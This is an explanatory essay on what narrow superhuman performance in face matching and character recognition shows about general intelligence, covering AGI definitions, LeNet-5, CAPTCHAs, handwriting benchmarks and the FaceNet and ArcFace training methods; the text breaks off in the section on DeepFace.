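# Narrow superhuman performance and general intelligence: what success at one perception task shows about AGI

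## What do "narrow", "superhuman" and "general intelligence" mean?

Face matching is the task of judging whether two images show the same person. People, even professionals, are poor at matching unfamiliar faces. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with the people presenting them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. Software does much better. In a 2021 simulation of airline boarding by NIST, the US standards agency, the seven best algorithms identified at least 99.5% of passengers at the first attempt, using one stored image of each. The two figures come from different tests, so they can't be compared directly, but *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition* (Dunn, Varela and colleagues, 2025) describes face-recognition networks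 as at least equal to the best human performers.

A program can match a passport photograph to its owner better than nearly anyone and be unable to do anything else. It cannot read the name printed next to the photograph. It also cannot learn to judge whether the owner looks ill, so engineers would have to train another system for that.

Matching faces and reading printed characters are perception tasks, which turn sensory input, such as an image, into a judgement, such as whose face or which letter it shows. Machines now outdo most people at both. Commentators have at times treated each success as a milestone towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers dispute the exact definition of AGI, and the rival definitions lead to quite different assessments of a face matcher.

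### How a system learns a perception task

To build a program that tells faces apart, engineers give it many adjustable values, called weights, instead of writing the rules themselves. A procedure called supervised learning then uses labelled examples to set the weights, repeating a short cycle of steps.

The input is a pair of photographs, each stored as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. The program uses its weights to multiply and add these numbers, then returns a prediction between 0 (different people) and 1 (same person). Each pair has a label giving the right answer, and the error is the difference between the label and the prediction. Training then changes every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error.

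A toy case with a single weight shows the arithmetic. Let x measure how alike the spacing of the eyes is in the two photographs, and suppose x is 2 for a pair whose label is 1. The program returns 0.3, which is too low. A standard rule raises the weight on x by a small rate times the error times the input. With a rate of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) × 2 = 0.14. If the program uses the logistic function, the usual formula for turning a weighted sum into a probability, its output for the same pair rises only to about 0.36. Real networks have millions of weights, and developers of face matchers often train them on millions of images of thousands of people, according to *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018).

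After training, the engineers freeze the weights and test the program on items it has never processed. Without this step, a program that had only memorised its examples would look perfect. Phillips and colleagues, who tested four algorithms against people, checked that none had trained on images from the test collection. Success on unseen items shows that the program can handle new cases, but only cases of a familiar sort, within one known task, after many examples of that sort. The AI researcher François Chollet calls this ability local generalization in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019).

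A narrow system is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that handles many kinds of task on request, such as a large language model that also accepts images. Both can learn through the same cycle of prediction, error and adjustment. For language models, the next word of a text serves as the label. Language models differ from face matchers in what the training task requires and in what the trained model can do.

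### Human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers and a scoring rule. A human baseline is the score a particular group of people achieved on it under particular conditions. A system is superhuman on a task when it scores above a stated human baseline, and the term means little without one.

The study by Phillips and colleagues shows how much the choice of human comparison group matters. Their score is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect performance scores 1. The median student scored 0.68, the median fingerprint examiner 0.76 and the median forensic face examiner 0.93. The best algorithm, from 2017, scored 0.96, which made it superhuman against the median of every group. However, 35% of the face examiners beat it, and every group except the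 students included at least one person who made no errors. The examiners also had three months to complete the test, while the students had a single session.

The human benchmark also rises when people pool their judgements. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), by Towler, Dunn and colleagues, ten open-source networks averaged 87.6% on a forensic proficiency test, well above novices at 76.2% and not statistically different from individual examiners. Forensic laboratories, which submitted group decisions, reached 97.4%. The top of the human range is uncertain too. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) say it is still an open question how face-recognition technology compares with "super-recognizers", people with exceptional natural ability. They also object that Phillips and colleagues counted as a super-recognizer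 anyone who had scored above average on any test in the earlier literature.

### General intelligence as breadth

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) sets out the most widely used scheme for rating systems' progress towards AGI. It rates performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks over which the system reaches a given level of performance, and is either narrow or general.

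| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | voice assistants such as Siri | none |
| Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | none |
| Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | none |
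| Superhuman | better than every person | AlphaFold (protein structure) | none |

"Superhuman" is stricter here than in most discussion of benchmarks, since a system must beat everyone. The 2017 face matcher would not reach that level. Its actual level is harder to determine, because the scheme does not specify whether the "skilled adults" for this task are all sighted people or only trained ones. The matcher scored at the 98th percentile of students, which makes it Expert, but it beat only 73% of the face specialists, which makes it Competent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival AGI definitions, also finds that converting a percentile to a level needs further specification.

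The matcher remains a narrow system however well it performs. A system counts as general at a given level only if it reaches that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues therefore rated the language models of 2023 as Emerging, although those models already wrote short essays at a Competent standard. A general system must also be able to learn new skills, because no developer can prepare it in advance for every use.

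Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks that make up generality, say what share of them a system must pass, or offer a benchmark. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade generality in five steps. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they find a choice between narrow and general too coarse. For example, a matcher that also handled fingerprints would be slightly broader than one that did not, but Morris and colleagues' two-column table cannot record the difference.

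Some researchers would drop the performance scale instead. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because of the range of things they could do. Morris and colleagues answer that range without reliability is not enough. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), illustrates that the two scales are independent by comparing the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. He also describes how the meaning of "AGI" has drifted so far that OpenAI could say in September 2026 that it may have arrived. The face matcher, like the calculator, is too narrow to count as AGI under any definition that requires breadth.

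### General intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet thinks comparing scores measures the wrong thing, because a score measures skill, which is only the output of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors (the knowledge built into it), its experience, and how much the tasks differ from anything it has encountered.

A developer can therefore produce skill at a task by writing knowledge of the task into the program, as the builders of chess engines did, or by adding large amounts of training data. Chollet's example is a lookup table that stores past cases with the right responses and answers each new case with the response of the nearest stored one. Given unlimited data, such a table can reach any score on a video game without gaining the ability to do anything else. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the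 video game Dota 2, had the equivalent of 45,000 years of play behind it. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release players below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet explains why a high score still impresses people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with abilities that are useful for many other things. We can therefore reasonably infer general ability from a person's skill at chess, but a program may have acquired its skill in some other way, and then the inference is unjustified.

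Chollet's formal version of the theory separates the learner from the "skill program" it produces, though everyday speech treats the two as one machine. For a neural network, the learner includes the training procedure, and only the skill program runs in the evaluation phase. A finished face matcher is a skill program. It has plenty of skill, but intelligence is judged in the learner that produced it, by how many labelled faces the learner needed and how different the test faces were from the ones it had already processed. Joscha Bach, an AGI researcher whom Musser interviewed, applies much the same standard to the language models of 2026 when he says that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the entire internet.

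Chollet's definition is hard to apply because comparing a network's efficiency with a person's requires estimating how much knowledge of faces a newborn has inherited through evolution. He presents the definition as a useful guide for research and doesn't claim it is the only correct one.

### Are people general?

Both accounts use humans as the model of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that human intelligence is not general. They argue that evolution tuned humans for survival in the physical world, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, but he is bad at chess compared with programs that are not difficult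 to write.

LeCun had earlier given an example closer to perception, which *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) quotes. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting them in infancy and reconnecting them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still arrive, and a learner without assumptions could learn to interpret it. But LeCun is confident that the child would never see as well as other people, because the visual brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the image. This is a prediction about a thought experiment, but if it is right, human vision is itself specialised.

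Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and Elon Musk agreed. In their view, a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that no brain has enough of these, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

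The reply is correct if generality is measured over all possible problems, but that is a strange way to measure it. Goldfeder and colleagues rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, under which any two optimisation methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet, who also holds that people are general only in a limited sense, had already pointed out in 2019 that this average gives equal weight to kinds of problems that never arise in our universe. Across the tasks that somebody might actually want done, a person who can learn both chess and plumbing is far more general than any face matcher, and Carlsen's losses to computers don't change that.

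The point that human performance is an arbitrary mark on the scale still holds. A program that beats people at face matching has overtaken one species at one of that species' specialities. Goldfeder and colleagues don't see narrowness as a defect, because they expect specialists to beat generalists wherever resources are finite. They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to outperform people at any human task and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks. A face matcher with frozen weights learns none, so, as with Chollet, the thing to assess is whatever produced the program.

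### What a milestone might be evidence about

When a face matcher scores above a human baseline, the score may be evidence about the system, about the method used to build it, or about how close AGI is. People often switch between these interpretations without noticing.

The system is the frozen program. The benchmark tested this program, so the evidence is direct, and it remains valid as long as the program's input images resemble those in the test.

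The method is the network design, the training procedure and the way of gathering data. A widely useful method can produce a narrow system. If engineers used the same method to train systems on labelled letters or X-rays instead of faces, and those systems reached similar scores, the method would be more general than the face matcher. The face score alone cannot show this, so somebody has to test the method on those other tasks. The method may turn out to be narrow too. Chollet writes that after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, neither the program nor the knowledge gained from building it carried over to anything except similar board games.

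The claim that AGI is near is about the future of a whole field, so a score on one task supports it only if two other things are true. First, the method must extend to tasks for which nobody has millions of labelled examples, including learning new skills. Second, the obstacles that remain after that must be few, or at least ones that researchers can clear quickly. A face-matching score is not direct evidence of how many obstacles remain, and it is only weak evidence that the method will extend to other tasks until the method has worked on something other than faces.

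## How did machines learn to read characters, and does reading need general intelligence?

The earliest reading machines used template matching. They stored one picture of each character, laid the unknown character over each picture in turn, counted the pixels that agreed and reported the best match. This worked for one typeface, at one size, in a fixed position, and failed quickly when any of these changed. If a stroke one pixel wide moves one pixel to the side, it no longer overlaps its template at all. For years the practical answer was to change the print to suit the machine. The typeface OCR-A, from 1968, has odd, angular characters because its designers wanted them to be hard to confuse.

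Engineers also wrote programs that measured features, which are properties that stay the same when a character changes size or position, such as closed loops and free stroke ends. An 8 has two loops and no free ends, and a 6 has one of each. But some people close the top of a 4 and others leave it open, and an 8 written in a hurry may have only one complete loop. The engineers had to find every such exception and write it into the program. Programs that learned at all usually learned only how to weigh the features the engineers had already designed. Even Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, which newspapers described in 1958 as the beginnings of a thinking machine, trained only its last layer of connections.

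In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network that learned the features as well. They trained it on about 7,300 digits from ZIP codes on US mail, and it misread 5% of roughly 2,000 others. This design is called a convolutional network, and most later image recognition, including face matching, developed from it.

### The digit reader, step by step

LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) describe the best-known version, LeNet-5, in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*. They tested it on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a 28 by 28 grid of brightness values. LeNet-5 adds a blank margin two pixels wide, which makes the grid 32 by 32.

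The basic operation uses a filter, a 5 by 5 grid of weights. The program places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds up the 25 products and one extra constant. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the sum. If x is the image, w the filter and b the constant, the result at position (i, j) is

y(i, j) = b + Σ w(u, v) · x(i + u, j + v),

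where u and v each run from 0 to 4. A squashing function then keeps the result within fixed limits.

A made-up filter shows what this achieves. The five weights in its middle column are 1, the other twenty are −0.25, and b is 0. Ink counts as 1 and blank paper as 0. The sum is 0 over blank paper, 5 − 5 = 0 over solid ink, and 1 − 1 = 0 over a horizontal stroke one pixel thick, but it is 5 over a vertical stroke of the same thickness in the middle column. The filter detects thin vertical strokes anywhere in the image because it visits every position. In LeNet-5, training, not a person, sets the weights, through the same cycle of prediction, error and adjustment that trains a face matcher.

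A 5 by 5 filter fits into a 32 by 32 grid at 28 positions in each direction, so each filter produces a 28 by 28 map of where its pattern occurs. The next step, pooling, averages each 2 by 2 block, which halves the map's height and width. Pooling discards some information about exact position, so shifting a stroke by a pixel changes the result only a little, whereas the same shift made the templates fail. A second round of filters works on the pooled maps and detects combinations of strokes, such as corners. Later stages combine the results into 84 numbers.

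| Stage | Output | Adjustable weights |
|---|---|---|
| 6 filters | 6 maps, 28 × 28 | 156 |
| Pooling | 6 maps, 14 × 14 | 12 |
| 16 filters | 16 maps, 10 × 10 | 1,516 |
| Pooling | 16 maps, 5 × 5 | 32 |
| Combination of all maps | 120 numbers | 48,120 |
| Further combination | 84 numbers | 10,164 |
| Comparison with ten fixed patterns | 10 distances | none |

The network has 60,000 weights in total. Without shared filters, the first stage alone would need nearly five million, because each of its 4,704 outputs would need its own weight for each of the 1,024 pixels. The last stage is template matching again. The designers drew an idealised version of each of the ten digits on a 7 by 12 grid, and the network outputs the digit whose drawing is closest to the 84 numbers. This works because the earlier stages have removed most of the variation between writers.

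### The error on MNIST

LeNet-5 misread 0.95% of the test digits. In the same paper, comparing each image directly with stored examples gave an error of 5%, and a single layer of weights gave 12%. Adding artificially distorted copies of the training digits reduced LeNet-5's error to 0.8%. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt reached 0.4% in 2003 using elastic distortions. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, averaged the outputs of 35 convolutional networks and reached 0.23%.

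They compared this with a human error of about 0.2%, an estimate from LeCun's group in the 1990s. On 10,000 images, that means 23 mistakes against about 20. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size, so it is fair to call the system equal to people but not superhuman. The benchmark could hardly have settled the matter anyway, because about 15 of its 10,000 test labels were wrong, as Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found in 2021.

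None of this progress required general intelligence. The network that read handwritten digits in 1998 had fewer weights than MNIST has images, and later gains came from more computing power, more distorted copies of the training images, and averaging the outputs of several networks.

### Hofstadter on the letter A

Sixteen years before LeNet-5, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter gave a reason to think that letters are much harder than this. The computer scientist Donald Knuth had written Metafont, a program that draws letters from numerical settings such as the width of a serif. As a demonstration, Knuth printed Psalm 23 with 28 settings that changed slightly at every character, so the type drifted from an old-fashioned style to a modern one. In *Metafont, Metamathematics, and Metaphysics*, Hofstadter (1982) admired the program but thought it would lead readers to believe, wrongly,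 that one machine with a finite number of "knobs" could produce every possible A.

Such a machine would have to meet two conditions: completeness, which means it can draw every A, and consistency, which means it can draw only A's. Either condition is easy to meet alone, but meeting both at once is difficult. A program that prints every pattern of black and white pixels on a 28 by 28 grid will print every A that fits there, but also some 10^236 other pictures. Hofstadter writes that "it is hard—very hard—to write a screening program" that keeps all the A's and throws out the K's, the frogs and the grandmothers.

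Hofstadter suggests that no program can list every possible "A" and nothing else, by analogy with Gödel's theorem that no consistent, sufficiently powerful formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic. Logicians call a set "productive" if, for any program that lists only members of the set, there is a mechanical way to find a member that the program misses. The truths of arithmetic form such a set, and Hofstadter proposes that the A's do too, though he calls this "not a mathematically provable fact but a metaphor".

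As evidence, Hofstadter prints 56 capital A's from a lettering catalogue and tests the rule that an A is closed at the top and open at the bottom. The A in the typeface Stop seems to be neither. Another typeface, Shatter, is a broken-up Helvetica. Once Shatter exists, anyone can add a "shatter" setting to a program that draws Helvetica, but nobody describing Helvetica beforehand would have thought of one. In *Letter Spirit*, a later project on designing alphabets by computer, Hofstadter and McGraw (1993) restricted letters to 56 short line segments on a small grid. Even within this limit, people had designed hundreds of versions of each letter.

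Hofstadter does not say in the article that a machine needs general intelligence to recognise letters. His main claim is that the recipe for A is beyond any "finite entity (inanimate mechanism or animate organism)", which includes people. People plainly read without possessing the recipe, so its absence can't show that machines are unable to read. Zender (2026), in *Why Meta-Font Struck a Nerve*, an editorial introducing a reprint of the article, credits Hofstadter with showing that "machines are limited by being… machines", but leaves out that the claim also applies to people. Hofstadter also expected that a program could design typefaces, and even that it would have a taste of its own.

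Hofstadter's account of how letters work loosely resembles LeNet-5. He proposes that a letter consists of "roles", such as a crossbar or a post, which many letters share. A candidate stroke gets a score from several tests, none of them essential, and fills the role if the score passes a threshold. Similar letters such as h and k then compete to be the result. A convolutional network also computes weighted scores for parts that many characters share, and its classes also compete. But Hofstadter's roles are concepts that include information about style, which the network discards. Still, he mainly argued against fixed geometric rules, which the engineers who built digit readers had also given up.

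### What the benchmark left out

MNIST tests neither of Hofstadter's conditions, so LeNet-5 is not a counterexample to his claim, even though it has a finite set of parameters and reads the digits nearly perfectly. Census employees and high-school students wrote the digits in their normal handwriting, so the dataset has no equivalent of Shatter. Every test image is a digit, so the program never has to reject anything. If it were given a picture of a frog, the closest of its ten patterns would still be a digit.

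Each image also holds a single digit, already cut out, scaled to a standard size and centred. On a real cheque, digits can touch, and a program must work out where each one ends before identifying it. LeCun and colleagues spent much of their 1998 paper on this problem, called segmentation, and banks used the resulting system to read several million cheques a day.

The milestone was recognizing clean, separate characters from a known alphabet. The open-ended problem includes text in any style and with any damage, as well as marks that are ambiguous until the reader knows what the text means. In a famous example from the 1950s, Oliver Selfridge wrote THE CAT with the same malformed letter in the middle of both words, and people read it as an H in the first and an A in the second without noticing. The two shapes are identical, but a list of English words is enough to tell which letter is meant.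 Other ambiguities require grammar or knowledge of the subject to resolve, and in those cases reading might require something like general intelligence.

### AI-complete problems

Researchers call a problem AI-complete if solving it would amount to solving AI as a whole. The name imitates "NP-complete" from computing theory. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in a large class called NP, because mathematicians have shown how to translate every problem in the class into any NP-complete one. In 2013, Roman Yampolskiy proposed a parallel definition, under which a problem is AI-complete if people can solve it and every other problem people can solve can be efficiently translated into it. Researchers mostly lack such translations for the problems usually called AI-complete, so in practice they use the label because they believe those problems can't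 be solved without solving AI as a whole.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would not be exclusively a chess player, and that such programs would be "programs of general intelligence." Deep Blue, a narrow system, provided the counterexample in 1997. According to Melanie Mitchell's book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019), Hofstadter told a meeting at Google in 2014 that he had been "dead wrong".

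His wider view of AI also changed. In an interview excerpted in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* (2023), he says he had expected anything remotely like a human mind to be hundreds of years away, because computers were rigid and thought is fluid. He now fears that machines will soon overtake people, though he can't say whether in five years or twenty. He says he was shaken by chess and Go programs, translation programs, and language models that answer hard questions and write poetry. He doesn't list digit readers, although they had equalled people a decade earlier. That omission is consistent with Hofstadter and McGraw, who note that much work had been done on character recognition while AI had "little to say about letter-concepts". He seems never to have regarded success on clean characters as progress on the problem he cared about.

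### CAPTCHAs

For some years, distorted text was the best-known example of a reading task thought to be beyond machines. In *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security*, von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) proposed that websites keep programs out by setting a test that most people pass and current programs fail. They thought that even breaking the test would be useful, because it would mean solving a hard AI problem.

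Their definition of "hard" is weaker than AI-completeness. A problem consists of a set of possible items, the probability that each item comes up, and the right answers. A program solves it to level δ in time τ if it answers within τ and is right with probability at least δ. The problem is hard if no current program does this and the AI community agrees that such a program would be difficult to find. Hardness in this sense depends on the state of the art and expert opinion, so a problem can suddenly stop being hard.

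In 2003, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik wrote a program that read the words in EZ-Gimpy, a CAPTCHA used by Yahoo, 92% of the time. It compared local shapes with those of known letters, then chose among the 561 words the test used. On the harder Gimpy, which overlaid several words, it succeeded 33% of the time. Even that rate makes the test ineffective, because an attacker can try thousands of times.

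Kumar Chellapilla and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2005 that convolutional networks were already better than people at recognising single distorted characters. People were still better at segmentation, or separating the characters from one another, so CAPTCHA designers crowded the letters together, but that defence failed too. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues at Google built a convolutional network to read whole house numbers without first splitting them into digits, and in 2014 they reported that it read the hardest category of Google's own text CAPTCHAs with 99.8% accuracy.

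These programs could only read short strings of characters. Experts had agreed that the task was hard, and they were right by their own definition, but they could infer little from its difficulty about whether the solution would be general.

### Learning a new character from one example

All these systems needed many examples of every character, whereas a person can usually recognize an unfamiliar letter after seeing it once. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) built a benchmark for this ability in *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*. Their dataset, Omniglot, has 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In the main test, a person or program sees one image of a new character and must find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 characters from that alphabet.

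People had an error rate of 4.5%, a standard convolutional network 13.5%, and the paper's own program 3.3%. The program represents a character as a procedure for drawing it, which specifies the number of strokes, the pen movements in each stroke, and how the strokes join. It learns which movements and joins are common from 30 other alphabets, using recordings of the pen as well as the finished images. Given one new character, it searches for procedures that could have produced it, then calculates how likely each procedure is to have produced the candidates, allowing for an unsteady hand.

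By Chollet's standard, this is a better sign of intelligence than a digit score, because the program acquires a new skill from very little experience. But much of this efficiency comes from built-in knowledge that characters consist of strokes made by a moving pen, and the program would be useless for learning a new face or animal. More general learning methods did less well. When Lake and colleagues reviewed progress in 2019, a leading one still had an error rate of about 14% on the original test. Learning a letter from one example therefore doesn't require general intelligence either, as long as people build in the right assumptions.

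### Historical handwriting

Old handwriting combines most of the omitted difficulties. The handwriting is unfamiliar, the paper is stained, the spelling varies, and a reader often works out an unclear word from what the writer probably meant. Until recently, archives used specialised software, which often had to be trained on the particular handwriting.

In *Unlocking the Archives*, Humphries, Leddy and colleagues (2024) compared specialised software with general-purpose models on English documents from the 18th and 19th centuries. The general-purpose models got 5.7% to 7% of characters wrong, somewhat fewer than the specialised program Transkribus. In October 2025 Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University, tried an unreleased Google model on a few difficult pages. It got about 1.7% of characters wrong, or 0.6% not counting punctuation and capital letters.

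He also described an entry in a merchant's account book from 1758. The clerk had recorded a loaf of sugar with the figure "145", a price of 1 shilling and 4 pence, and a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. The model transcribed the figure as 14 lb 5 oz. This fits the arithmetic, because 229 pence at 16 pence a pound buys 14 and 5/16 pounds, or 14 pounds and 5 ounces. The figure "145" doesn't show the units. The model may have worked backwards from the total, as a historian would, or it may have relied on knowing the usual weight of sugar loaves, and one entry isn't enough to tell which. Strictly, the answer was also a transcription error, because the clerk did not write "lb" or "oz".

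Machines do less well on a broader test, *socOCRbench* (2026), a private benchmark of the messy documents that social scientists use. Its 280 full pages come from five world regions and include printed text, handwritten text and handwritten tables. A perfect transcription would get an overall score of 1. In May 2026 the leader, Google's general-purpose Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.64. The older open-source reader Tesseract scored 0.10, partly because the tester had set it up for only four European languages. On Western European pages alone, the share of text that needed no correction was 69% for Gemini and 40% for Tesseract.

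The scores by document type are more informative. On printed text, dots.ocr 1.5, a small model built for reading documents, scored 0.75, compared with 0.70 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On handwritten text it scored 0.47 to Gemini's 0.65, and on handwritten tables 0.09 to Gemini's 0.58. The specialist model fell far behind only where the characters were unclear, as one would expect if reading them takes more than recognizing their shapes.

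Broad ability does not guarantee good reading. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored only 0.31 to 0.34 overall, mainly because it got almost no credit for tables, and several small document-reading models scored about as well or better. More reasoning did not help the smaller models either. When the tester turned GPT-5 Mini's reasoning setting down from medium to minimal, its score rose from 0.25 to 0.45. If the hard cases needed careful inference, as in the sugar-loaf example, less reasoning should have lowered the score, though longer reasoning may have hurt for another reason, such as a limit on output length. *socOCRbench* gives no human baseline, so these scores don't show whether any model reads such pages better than an archivist.

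Hofstadter's literal claim has not been refuted, because no benchmark contains every possible A and no system has been shown to accept all of them and nothing else. But it has held up less well as a guide to what machines need in order to read, since narrow systems have learned to read clean digits, distorted words and even unfamiliar alphabets. General-purpose models read old handwriting better than specialist systems do, but they differ in size and training data as well as in breadth. A narrow system with a good statistical model of 18th-century account books might close much of the gap. One test would be to compare the systems on meaningless strings of letters in the same clerk's handwriting. If the general models lead because they understand the text, their lead should disappear.

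## How did machines come to match faces better than people?

A digit reader chooses among ten classes fixed in advance, but a face matcher has to work for people who were never in its training data, often from a single photograph of each. Engineers therefore needed a network whose output would be useful for any face.

### Two tasks and two kinds of error

In verification, a program checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it with their face. In identification, the program works out who a person is by comparing one photograph, the probe, with a stored collection of photographs of many people, the gallery. It then ranks the gallery photographs by similarity to the probe.

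A verification program can make two kinds of error. Its false match rate is the share of different-person pairs of photographs that it accepts as the same person, and its false non-match rate is the share of same-person pairs that it rejects. Making a program stricter lowers the first rate and raises the second, so either rate means little without the other. A program that accepted every pair, for example, would have a false non-match rate of zero.

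In identification, NIST calls the corresponding errors a false alarm, when the program matches the probe to the wrong person in the gallery, and a miss, when it fails to match the probe to the right one. How much each matters depends on the use. Detectives can look through a ranked list of candidates and discard the wrong ones. At an aircraft gate there is seldom anyone to check the match, so false alarms must be rare.

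### From a face to a list of numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that a network computes from one photograph, so that similar inputs get nearby lists. A program can compute the embeddings of a gallery once and store them. For each new probe, it runs the network once, then compares the new list with the stored ones. A network that instead took two photographs at once and returned the probability that they match would have to run a million times for every probe to search a gallery of a million photographs.

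Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, describe a system of this kind that they built at Google. A face detector first finds the face and crops the image tightly around it. A convolutional network, much larger than LeNet-5 but built on the same principle, turns the crop into 128 numbers. The program then scales the list so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, which places every face on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. To compare two faces a and b, it subtracts the lists number by number, squares the differences and adds them:

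d(a, b) = Σ (aₖ − bₖ)².

This squared distance runs from 0, for identical lists, to 4, for points on opposite sides of the sphere. If it is below a threshold, the program reports that the two faces belong to the same person. For their main benchmark, Schroff and colleagues chose the threshold on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until each tenth had been the test set once. The best threshold was 1.242 in nine of the ten rounds.

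Suppose the network represents each photograph with only two numbers. It places one photograph of Anna at (1, 0), another at (0.8, 0.6), and a photograph of Beth at (0.75, −0.66). The squared distance between Anna's two photographs is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. The squared distance between Anna's first photograph and Beth's is 0.25² + 0.66², or about 0.5. Both are below the threshold of 1.242, so the program would accept Beth as Anna, and the network needs more training.

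### The triplet loss

FaceNet's training uses three photographs at a time: an anchor, another photograph of the same person, and a photograph of someone different. The error for the three, called the triplet loss, is

loss = max(0, d(anchor, same) − d(anchor, different) + margin).

Schroff and colleagues set the margin at 0.2. For Anna and Beth, the loss is 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.1. Beth's photograph is already 0.1 further from the anchor than Anna's second photograph, but the loss stays above zero until the gap reaches 0.2. Training therefore changes the weights slightly to move Anna's two photographs closer together and Beth's further away. If the distances become 0.35 and 0.6, the sum is −0.05, so the loss is zero and these three photographs no longer affect the weights.

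Most triplets picked at random have no effect from the start, because most strangers look quite different from the anchor. Schroff and colleagues therefore looked for difficult ones. But when they always took the most similar stranger, the network could collapse early in training and give every face the same list, probably because this can lower the loss. For example, if the stranger is at a distance of 0.4 from the anchor and the second photograph of the same person is at 0.5, the loss is 0.3. Giving every face the same list makes both distances zero and cuts the loss to 0.2. So they chose strangers who, like Beth, were further from the anchor than the matching photograph but still inside the margin. For these the loss is already below 0.2, so a collapse would raise it.

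To do this, Schroff and colleagues trained their network on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people, for 1,000 to 2,000 hours on a cluster of computers. When they trained a smaller network on 26 million images instead of 2.6 million, the share of same-person pairs it accepted rose from 76.3% to 85.1%, but another tenfold increase in images raised it only to 86.2%.

### What ArcFace changed

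The number of possible triplets grows very quickly with the number of photographs, and useful ones are hard to find. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) does not use triplets. It gives each person in the training data a centre, a direction on the sphere that the program learns along with the network's weights. Training compares each face with the centres, and the error is small when the face is clearly nearest to its own person's centre.

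The new element is a handicap of 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees, which the program adds to the angle between the face and its own centre before making the comparison. Suppose a face lies 40 degrees from its own centre and 60 degrees from the nearest other one. An ordinary classifier would already have the right answer. With the handicap, the 40 degrees count as 69, so the answer counts as wrong and training continues to pull the face towards its centre. This produces tight clusters with wide gaps between them, which leaves room for people the network has never processed.

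Earlier methods had also used centres and margins, but ArcFace added the margin to the angle itself. Deng and colleagues compared it with a triplet loss using the same network and training photographs. On AgeDB-30, a test in which two photographs of a person can be decades apart, ArcFace was right on 95.2% of pairs and the triplet loss on 90.0%.

### Passing the human figure

Labeled Faces in the Wild is a benchmark of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 public figures. Its standard test has 6,000 pairs of photographs. Researchers compared their programs' accuracy with the 97.53% that people scored when shown only cropped faces.

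Taigman, Yang and colleagues at Facebook nearly reached this figure in *DeepFace* (2014), with 97.35%. They trained a network on 4.4 million photographs to name which of 4,030 people each one showed. Then they removed the final naming stage and used the numbers from the stage before it as the embedding. Much of the accuracy came from a hand-designed alignment step, in which the program located 67 points on each face, fitted them to an average three-dimensional head, and warped the image until the face pointed forwards. A single network's accuracy fell to 87.9% without any alignment. Alignment with only a simple classifier in place of the deep network still gave 91.4%.

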